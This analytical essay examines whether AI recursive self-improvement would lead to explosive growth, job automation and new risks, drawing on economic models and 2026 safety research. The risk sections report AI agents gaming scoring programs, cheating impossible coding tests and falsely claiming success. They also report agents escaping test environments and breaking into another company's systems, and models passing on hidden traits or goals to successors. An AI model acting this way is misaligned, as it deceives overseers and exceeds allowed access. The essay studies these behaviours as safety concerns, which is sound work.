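In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that cheap research labour from AI will probably bring about a century of progress in technology as a whole, at the past century's average pace, in under ten years. If progress after 1925 had been ten times as fast, astronauts would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

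With the λ of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the economy, going ten times as fast would take about 22 times as much research effort at the start, and more as ideas got harder to find. They calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold and the work done per unit of compute was growing tenfold. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing once AI catches up with human researchers and no software feedback loop takes off, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. So a century of progress in a decade doesn't require an intelligence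 explosion, though one would make it easier.

Experiments are the obvious difficulty, since putting more researchers on a drug trial doesn't make it finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario. But the size of the allowance is a guess, and it works only if more thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Otherwise no amount of thinking is enough, just as extra AI researchers might achieve nothing without chips.

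They also point out that overall progress is an average, so it could reach a century's worth in ten years even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That is a reasonable defence of the headline figure, but it doesn't support the last-job argument, because a century's progress in mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics would leave most physical jobs much as they are.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical work to be automated in stages. An intelligence explosion would lead to a technology explosion, in which AI speeds up research in general. Better robots would then lead to an industrial explosion, in which machines mine materials, build factories and assemble more machines, so industry can grow without waiting for more workers. In 2025 they described general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". The main barriers they see are control,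 which is a problem for AI research, and cost, which tends to fall as production rises. Solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, cutting their price to a tenth would take a roughly 150-fold increase in total production. People would have to help build the first robots, so the industrial explosion would start slowly.

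### When growth becomes explosive

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much automation it would take for a whole economy's growth to keep accelerating. In the model, automation creates two feedback loops. AI workers improve software and chips, which makes more AI workers available. They also raise the economy's output, some of which pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The second loop matters because it supplies extra chips, which a software intelligence explosion would have to do without.

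Whether an economy meets this condition depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in each technology, and what share of tasks machines perform in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to meet it, and that automating 8 per cent would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating chip research counts for several times as much as automating the production of goods, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

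These figures depend on an assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another. The model sets this elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Suppose machines do a tenth of an economy's tasks, and their work increases tenfold while everything else stays the same. If σ is 1, output rises by 26 per cent, and by another 26 per cent with each further tenfold increase. If σ is 0.5, tasks are poorer substitutes for one another. The first tenfold increase then adds 10 per cent to output, and even unlimited machine work would add only 11 per cent in total.

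Jones and Tonetti estimate that σ is well below 1. In their model, from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, but output depends on "weak links", the tasks that people still do and get better at only slowly. Growth accelerates very gradually. An early draft projected that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

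Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough. This is a good answer about growth, but the model can't show whether other jobs would follow AI research, because the economists choose how far and how fast automation spreads and the model calculates the consequences.

Forecasts differ enormously as a result. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 per cent to US GDP over ten years with the view that world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Ten years of 30 per cent growth would make the world economy nearly 14 times as large.

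### Work that is hard to score

An AI could improve without limit on one measure and still fall short on a broader one. Ord applies this to efficiency, arguing that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that does well at tasks where no algorithm can rate the result. Training data also lacks much of what people know from context or can't put into words. An explosion in efficiency could therefore end with a system that is superhuman at some work and worse than an ordinary person at the rest.

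AI research also includes open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. In such a test, as *What will be left for us to work on?* describes it, the agents get a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have spent months on without yet publishing their work. The judges therefore know the subject well, and the agents can't find the answer online.

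If agents can't yet do open-ended research, nobody has fully automated AI design, and the claim that other jobs would follow remains untested. A system that automated all of it would need good judgement about which questions are worth asking, so it would be good at one kind of work that no algorithm can score. A system that can do an AI researcher's whole job would therefore be fairly strong evidence that other jobs would follow, while one that only makes training cheaper would be much weaker evidence. Even in the first case, skill at choosing experiments may not carry over to work such as calming a frightened patient.

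### What replacing a nurse would take

A company with a fully automated AI researcher might want to replace hospital nurses. Some of a nurse's work is desk work, such as keeping records and planning shifts, which AI could take over quickly. The rest includes lifting patients, finding a vein, noticing that somebody looks worse than an hour ago, and persuading a confused person to take a tablet. The times below are rough assumptions, not forecasts, but they show which steps automated research would shorten.

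| Step | With human researchers | With automated researchers | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record how nurses work | 3 years | 1 year | Hospitals, nurses and patients have to agree |
| Develop the robot | 10 years | 2 years | Somebody has to build and test prototypes |
| Try it on patients | 5 years | 2 years | Patients recover at their own speed |
| Get legal permission | 3 years | 2 years | Lawmakers and regulators have to settle who is liable |
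| Build enough robots | 9 years | 5 years | Factories have to expand |
| Total | 30 years | 12 years | |

Automated researchers develop the robot five times as fast, but the whole process is only 2.5 times as fast. Even if developing the robot took no time, the process would still take ten years. The company could overlap some steps, for example by building factories during the trials, but it might have to refit them if the design changed.

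The data needed to automate other jobs may be hard to collect. Hospital records show which drug a nurse gave, but not why the nurse went back early to check on the patient. Nurses know their reasons but have little incentive to help train their replacement. *AI development as the first fully-automated job* raises this problem for work in general.

Using more robots can shorten some trials. Suppose nurses make a serious medication error once in 10,000 doses. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot's error rate is no higher, the company needs about 30,000 doses in a row without such an error. A hundred robots that each gave 30 doses a day could do this in ten days. But no sensible hospital would start with a hundred untested robots, and adding robots wouldn't speed up the discovery of harm that takes three months to appear.

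Reliability could also lag behind ability. Narayanan reports that leading models became far more accurate over roughly two years, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of its tasks, or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any of them. A hospital could give the first agent useful work, but somebody would have to watch the second constantly.

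The last step is manufacturing. A country with a million nurses might need 300,000 robots, since a robot can work round the clock. A manufacturer that made 1,000 in the first year and doubled its output every year would reach that total in the ninth year. If it quadrupled its output every year, it would get there in the fifth.

Nurses could lose their jobs sooner, without robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to manage human workers while robots are still scarce. A hospital could give less qualified assistants a camera and an earpiece, and let AI supply the nurse's expertise. On the assumptions in the table, collecting the data, running the trials and getting legal permission would take about five years instead of 12. The wards would still be full of human staff, but they would earn less than the nurses they replaced. Patients might object to robots or to AI-guided assistants, and research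 can't settle whether they are entitled to a human nurse.

### Whether institutions would set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes speed limits at every stage between a new method and its widespread use.

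Electricity is their main historical example. According to Narayanan, factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little. The large gains came after they had reorganised their factories around the assembly line, with power wherever a machine needed it, which took 40 years. Medicine has similar delays, since the trials for a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years. A decade ago, Narayanan recalls, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be all but extinct within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown. Narayanan concludes that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

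Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as changeable. They ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and how regulators could change their procedures. Their opponents think AI itself would remove many of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

The best reason to agree is that AI, unlike electricity, could help reorganise the workplaces that adopt it. A capable enough AI could plan a factory's new layout, train the staff and prepare the licence application. New companies could also use AI workers from the start and undercut older ones that were slow to reorganise. Anthropic's switch to AI-written code showed that adoption can be fast, though few employers are as eager to automate their own work or as well equipped to do it.

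The radiologists' history, like the translators', is weak evidence about full automation. If a machine could do a radiologist's whole job, hospitals might not need 40 years to respond. Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of work. A company that buys translations can switch to a machine without anyone's permission. Nursing is much harder to change quickly, because AI can't speed up patients' recovery in clinical trials or votes in parliament. But if one country licensed robot nurses early and they did well, other countries would find it harder to refuse them.

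### The US economy in late 2026

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, national statistics ought to show it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. Labour's share of output was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

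The growth figures are less dramatic than they sound. An annual rate shows how much output per hour would rise if the whole year went like the quarter. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent in those three months and by 2.4 per cent over the full year, revised from the 2.1 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent a year. At 2.4 per cent a year, output per hour doubles in 29 years, while an economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles in less than three.

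Quarterly GDP growth is also erratic. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. Building data centres adds to GDP even if the AI they run never replaces a worker.

Labour's share of income is more suggestive of machines replacing workers. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent and hourly pay by only 0.7 per cent after inflation, so most of the gain went elsewhere. Profits rising for other reasons could also explain this. The same Bureau of Labor Statistics release shows no change in hours worked during the quarter, so there is no sign of mass replacement. There is also no sign of an industrial explosion, since output per hour in manufacturing fell slightly over the year.

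These statistics show that the AI of 2026 has not produced exceptional growth in the wider economy, even though METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. They don't refute the claim that other jobs would follow, because that claim concerns a system that can do all of AI research. If weak links hold output back until machines can do nearly everything, growth could look ordinary until quite late, and the statistics would give little warning before it accelerated.

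### Wages and ownership

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek examine what happens to growth and wages when AI can replace labour. According to Central Banking's summary, *AI could trigger explosive growth*, they warn that growth could accelerate dramatically while workers' share of income falls to zero.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and workers receive 53, close to the current US share. If output rises tenfold and labour's share falls to 10 per cent, workers receive 100, nearly twice as much as before. If the share falls to 5 per cent, they receive 50, slightly less than before, while the owners' income rises from 47 to 950. If the share falls to zero, workers earn nothing, however much output grows.

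Tasks that machines can't do could protect wages for a while. As machine work becomes abundant it gets cheaper, and employers compete for people to do the remaining tasks. If AI could design a house but not install its pipes, plumbers might become very well paid. Their high pay would end once a machine could do the whole job for, say, $5 an hour, because few customers would pay a person much more for the same work. Wages could therefore rise through much of the transition and collapse near the end, so rising pay would not be a reliable sign that workers were safe.

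After that, a household's income would depend on what it owned and what the government gave it. A family with a large pension invested in shares would benefit from the growth, while one that rented its home and had no savings would not. Competition would determine which owners gained most. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, they would push the price down towards the running cost. Most of the gains would then go to customers and to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, electricity and land. If one company's lead in self-improvement kept rivals out, it could keep much more of the gains and also acquire political power. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Without that, or much wider ownership, many people could be poor even though the economy produced more than enough for everybody.

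## How self-improvement changes the risks

Advanced AI could help somebody design a deadly virus, or escape its operators' control, even if people designed every version of it. Self-improvement affects how quickly such dangers arrive and how well people can respond. Chan and colleagues (September 2026) and Ord warn that self-improvement could leave less time to react, weaken human oversight, pass faults from one system to the next, make each new system a bigger advance on the last, and widen the leader's advantage over everyone else.

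All of these make it harder to meet Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. In a self-improvement loop, every machine in the chain has to meet this condition, and people have to confirm that each one does while the machines are changing quickly.

### Less time to react

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that speed, a three-month safety test would span two and a half years of progress at today's pace. By the time the results arrived, a company's newest internal model could be far ahead of the one tested. If the company waited for the results before going further, a rival that skipped the test could overtake it.

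Faster progress would matter less if defences sped up equally. Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding would all lag behind. Chan and colleagues think the balance depends on the field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they might keep pace. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and inject each dose of a vaccine.

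Chan and colleagues also give reasons there might be more time than this suggests. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, and new technologies would still need experiments, supply chains and permits. These delays would slow many new weapons as well as inventions like robot nurses, but they offer little protection against dangers that need only computers, such as hacking or the manipulation of officials.

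### Less oversight

As AI takes over the research, people lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to recognise them. A researcher who reads a model's transcripts every day may spot odd behaviour that no test was designed to detect. If they start reading only an AI-written summary, they will probably miss it, and after a few years they may not know what odd behaviour looks like.

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. There is now eight times as much code to check, so reviews that once took an engineer one day a week would now take eight. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

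The company has responded by having Claude review the code as well. It calculated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers missed and that later caused failures of its website. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Combining many agents may make oversight harder still. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

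During 2026, AI agents acted outside their test environments in several incidents. In one, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses show that a company can still stop its systems when it notices a problem. But these agents had already got past controls that their developers expected to hold, even though they could not yet run AI research by themselves.

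### Faults that pass to the next system

A model that writes training data, grades answers or chooses experiments for its successor could pass on its faults. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones. Anthropic describes a more gradual risk, in which the rare misalignment of today's models becomes more frequent and less well understood as they build their successors.

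Even a small risk per generation adds up. If each generation of AI has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody repairs, the chance that no such fault has appeared is about 82 per cent after 20 generations (0.99<sup>20</sup>) and about 61 per cent after 50. With a 5 per cent risk, it is only about 36 per cent after 20. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on how often people would find and repair such faults.

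Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a fault can spread by accident from one model to another. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on insecure computer code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This "teacher" then generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10 per cent of the copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models. When they trained a copy on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, about 8 per cent of its answers were misaligned, against less than 1 per cent for the comparison models.

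Traits passed reliably only between models that had started from the same or nearly the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher takes one small training step from that shared start, a student that imitates its output on any subject will tend to move in the same direction. The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves. Still, the result suggests that a company that keeps updating one model runs a greater risk of passing on traits this way than one that trains each successor from scratch.

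Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. They studied small open models using LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a compact correction to them. Traits passed on best when the correction was medium-sized, and not at all when the researchers retrained every parameter. The effect also depended on the conversation's opening instructions. In one case, a student whose teacher liked wolves mentioned them in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 per cent when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 13 per cent when there were none.

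Nief and colleagues tested harmless preferences rather than misalignment, and OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so their results don't refute the finding about harmful answers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they chose simplistic. The two studies show that filtering data is not a complete safeguard, but the effect looks too erratic to be the main way faults would spread.

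Faults could also spread from one model to the next in more ordinary ways. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers hid a behaviour in a model and it survived later safety training. Even if developers found the source of an inherited fault, removing the fault might damage useful abilities or leave traces of it in later models.

Testing can make this worse, because it favours whatever passes the tests. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most simulated populations of models ended up deceptive, scoring well despite having poor values. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models kept deception down without reducing performance, but neither was enough alone. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that reusing one fixed set of safety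 tests for every generation would be a mistake.

A model might also pass on its goals deliberately. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) suggests that because a successor may share the model's origins and preferences, the model could regard it as another self and try to reproduce itself instead of following its instructions. More reassuringly, in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly revised their own prompts in 54 experiments, and none adopted values that favoured deception, manipulation or harm, even with complete freedom. However, the experiments measured what the models said about their values, not how they behaved. GPT-4o, for example, kept the same virtuous vocabulary through more than 100 revisions, and a judge shown unlabelled prompts could not tell the revised ones from the earlier ones.

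### Bigger steps between systems

People learn to handle a technology partly from the harm its weaker versions do. Ord argues that self-improvement would remove this opportunity by allowing larger jumps in capability between releases. If a company releases a model every six months, each release now contains half a year of progress. At ten times the pace, each release would contain five years' worth. For comparison, Claude went from being able to do four-minute tasks to 12-hour ones in two years.

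Society could lose the chance to learn from incidents like those of 2026, which revealed weaknesses in containment while the agents were still limited enough for OpenAI to stop work and change its procedures. If the next model had been five years more advanced, the same weaknesses might have become apparent only when they were much more dangerous.

Faster progress doesn't have to mean bigger jumps in capability from one system to the next, because the time between systems might also shrink. A company could then build many intermediate systems, each only slightly better than the last. It could release them one by one or let outsiders study them before release, as Anthropic did with METR. But each system might be in use for only a few weeks, so harm that takes months to appear would be discovered only after several newer systems had come out.

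### Wider leads

A lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate. Ord expects such gaps to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Chan and colleagues worry about what the leader could do with this advantage. Courts, elections, competitors and rival armies restrain the powerful only as long as nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. People with secret access to a company's best system could use it to persuade key officials. A coup today needs soldiers and civil servants to obey, and some may refuse. In the longer run, automating government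 work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs.

A rival that expected to fall too far behind to catch up might threaten or attack the leader while it still had a chance. That expectation alone could cause a conflict, even if r turned out to be below 1 and no intelligence explosion happened.

One reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive is that capabilities spread. If a follower goes through the same acceleration four months later, it will catch up once the leader's progress slows. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used it to do something lasting, such as disabling the rival's data centres or seizing control of a government. Some advances might also help defenders more than attackers, which would make the world more stable. But capabilities spread more slowly from internal models than from public ones, and a company that used its best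 system mainly for its own research would have little reason to release it.

### Getting AI to do the safety research

The usual answer to these worries is that AI would speed up safety research too, an idea already present in Good's proviso. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a direct test of this, the Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more intelligent than they are.

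A weak supervisor model with half a billion parameters judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and a stronger student model with four billion parameters had to learn from these judgements. The goal was for the student to do as well as if it had learned from correct judgements. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem separately but shared their findings on a forum. They sent their predictions to an outside program, which held the correct answers and returned only a score. In five days, the agents' best method almost reached the goal, while the human researchers' best method fell far short.

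The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Some used the scoring program to work out hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had anticipated none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The best method still worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another worked only in mathematics. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

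Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported stronger results in an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents reduced all ten faults they were given, including deception, flattery and making up facts, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to larger models. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had also beaten the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers tackled. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

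The same study included a case that resembles recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released after its full safety training. By this measure, a weaker system had made a stronger one safer. But Claude Sonnet 5 had spent those hours trying to improve the score on the same kind of audit, so real behaviour may have improved less. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

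Extending this success to the rest of safety research depends on people being able to check the results. Researchers can train a more capable model and measure its performance, but they can't give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would betray its users. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these.

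*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could go wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for research that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and produce more work than anybody can read carefully. Today's models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases.

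Sound studies can also lead to a false conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies test a dangerous model, and each has an even chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong assumption makes every study miss the danger, the chance rises to about 1 in 10. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

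Human researchers make similar mistakes, but they usually correct them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may not be possible in safety research, because people could discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. Good's condition is therefore incomplete, since a perfectly docile machine could sincerely tell people how to control it and still be wrong.

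Safety research might also speed up less than capability research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents trained each model for about half an hour, so they could try hundreds of ideas. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and if each test takes two days, only 15 fit in a month. If a quarter of safety research and a tenth of capability research had to stay at human speed, Amdahl's law would limit safety research to a fourfold speedup and capability research to a tenfold one. Automation would then produce much more safety research than people could alone, but safety research would still fall further behind capability research.

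### Improving together

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that companies build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of AI that replaces them. Developers would measure how well a model helps a person choose problems, design experiments and find errors, then train it to give better help, much as they now train models to write code. The people would also learn from the work, so both human and machine abilities would improve.

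Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI doing research together would be faster as well as safer. People and AI currently have different strengths, and past breakthroughs came after many false starts, a process that a good AI partner could shorten. People who take part at every step can also change direction when something looks wrong, and taking part would help them keep the expertise that oversight requires. But Weston and Foerster expect the process, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their proposal therefore affects how people would reach full automation, and in what condition, more than whether they would reach it.

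The main objection is that competition would push people out. Collaboration is faster only while people add something the AI lacks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea than when they chose their own. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. A company that kept people in every decision could lose to one that didn't. Anthropic acknowledges this pressure and says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

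People still contribute a good deal. They chose the faults and built the tests in these experiments, and METR found that models could not yet design a useful evaluation. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep people involved in deciding what to measure, which is also where people matter most for safety research. If models learned to do that well, companies would lose this commercial reason, but there would still be a need for people who could check the models' work.

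## Whether self-improvement is the decisive threshold

The last premise of the last-job argument is that the arrival of a machine that can design better machines decides what happens to the economy and to human safety. Good could treat this as a single moment because he assumed an explosion would follow as soon as a machine was better than people at design. Cunningham and colleagues separate the point at which AI research is "automatable" from self-sustaining acceleration. They call AI research automatable when AI can make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, whether or not companies let it. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

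If r is below 1, progress would slow down even with machines doing all the research. Progress could also become self-reinforcing while people still did an essential part of the work. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists explain that they stopped using RSI as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full autonomy.

### Measuring the feedback

The loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of each link and multiply the three numbers. If the product is above 1, an improvement leads to enough extra research to produce a larger one, and progress accelerates by itself.

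They put r, the link from research effort to algorithms, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. To link algorithms to capability, they use Epoch AI's capability index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop therefore sustains itself if seven more points triple research effort without new staff or chips, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

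Nobody has measured this last link directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly, starting from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude has since gained 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold uplift, or 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold uplift. The true figure per point is probably lower than 9 per cent, because the staff likely overestimated their uplift and research also depends on chips. On these figures, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift per point is rising.

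That rise matters because 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the condition depends on the latest ones. If the first 12 points added 5 per cent each, the last four must have added about 22 per cent each to reach the same total, which is well above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, it falls to about 8 per cent, and 9 per cent is enough. With the estimate for computer chess, 0.83, it rises to about 19 per cent. So the calculation is a useful way to set out the problem, but it is weak evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. The economists told METR's readers that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

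Company accounts could give a better answer. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much its research would gain from having more of them. Older estimates suggest that one index point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. On those estimates, for one point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share, but believe it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. They want companies to publish it, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces.

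Companies have so far released cruder figures. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, that quadruples the company's research labour. But the figure measures only how much AI contributes now, and the condition depends on how much the next model would add.

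### Crossing the line with people still at work

Suppose people still choose every experiment at a company, but each new index point lets them do 20 per cent more research. With r at 1, the product of the three links is 1.3, and progress accelerates with the same people and chips. Self-sustaining acceleration can therefore begin before full automation, though it might not last, since the people would eventually become the bottleneck.

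Crossing the threshold need not cause a sudden change. If the product is 0.5, an improvement from outside, such as a new group of researchers, leads to a second improvement half as large as the first, then a third a quarter as large, and so on, so the long-run total is twice the original improvement. At 0.9, the total is ten times the original. Just above 1, progress accelerates by itself but, as with r, too gradually to notice for years. A loop just below the threshold could therefore change the world more in a decade than one that has just passed it. Even at 9 per cent per point, the product is nearly 0.6, enough to more than double the long-run effect of any outside improvement.

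A self-improvement loop that clearly passes the threshold might still leave most of the economy unchanged, because AI only has to get better at the narrow skills that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop through the economy, in which AI's output pays for more chips, could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research. Automating jobs other than AI design could therefore also start an acceleration.

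### Yudkowsky, Hanson and later views

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had designed the human brain, and people had used it to improve almost everything except the brain itself. An AI that could redesign itself would remove this limit, and he expected progress to speed up so sharply that a single project might quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to improve as economies do, through many small advances made in different places. No project could make more than a fraction of these alone, so each would have to trade with others and copy them, and the gains would be broad and gradual.

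Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about whether capability comes mostly from a few general insights or from a large stock of accumulated knowledge. Modern AI gives some support to both sides. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Yudkowsky would expect the simple process, but the reliance on so much data, much of it written by people over centuries, is closer to Hanson's view. Hanson also looks right so far that gains spread, since open models trail the best closed ones by only months. But the debate was about what happens once AI does the research itself, and AI has only begun to do that.

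Yudkowsky's case for a sharp break never rested on self-improvement alone. He pointed to human intelligence, which was a break with the past even though our ancestors had not redesigned their own brains. He later added the example of Go programs, which were no threat to professional players but far surpassed them about two years later because researchers had found a better and simpler design. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conceded more in 2022. He thought people might stumble on AI that could design lethal nanotechnology before it could do much to improve itself, though self-improvement might still play an important early part.

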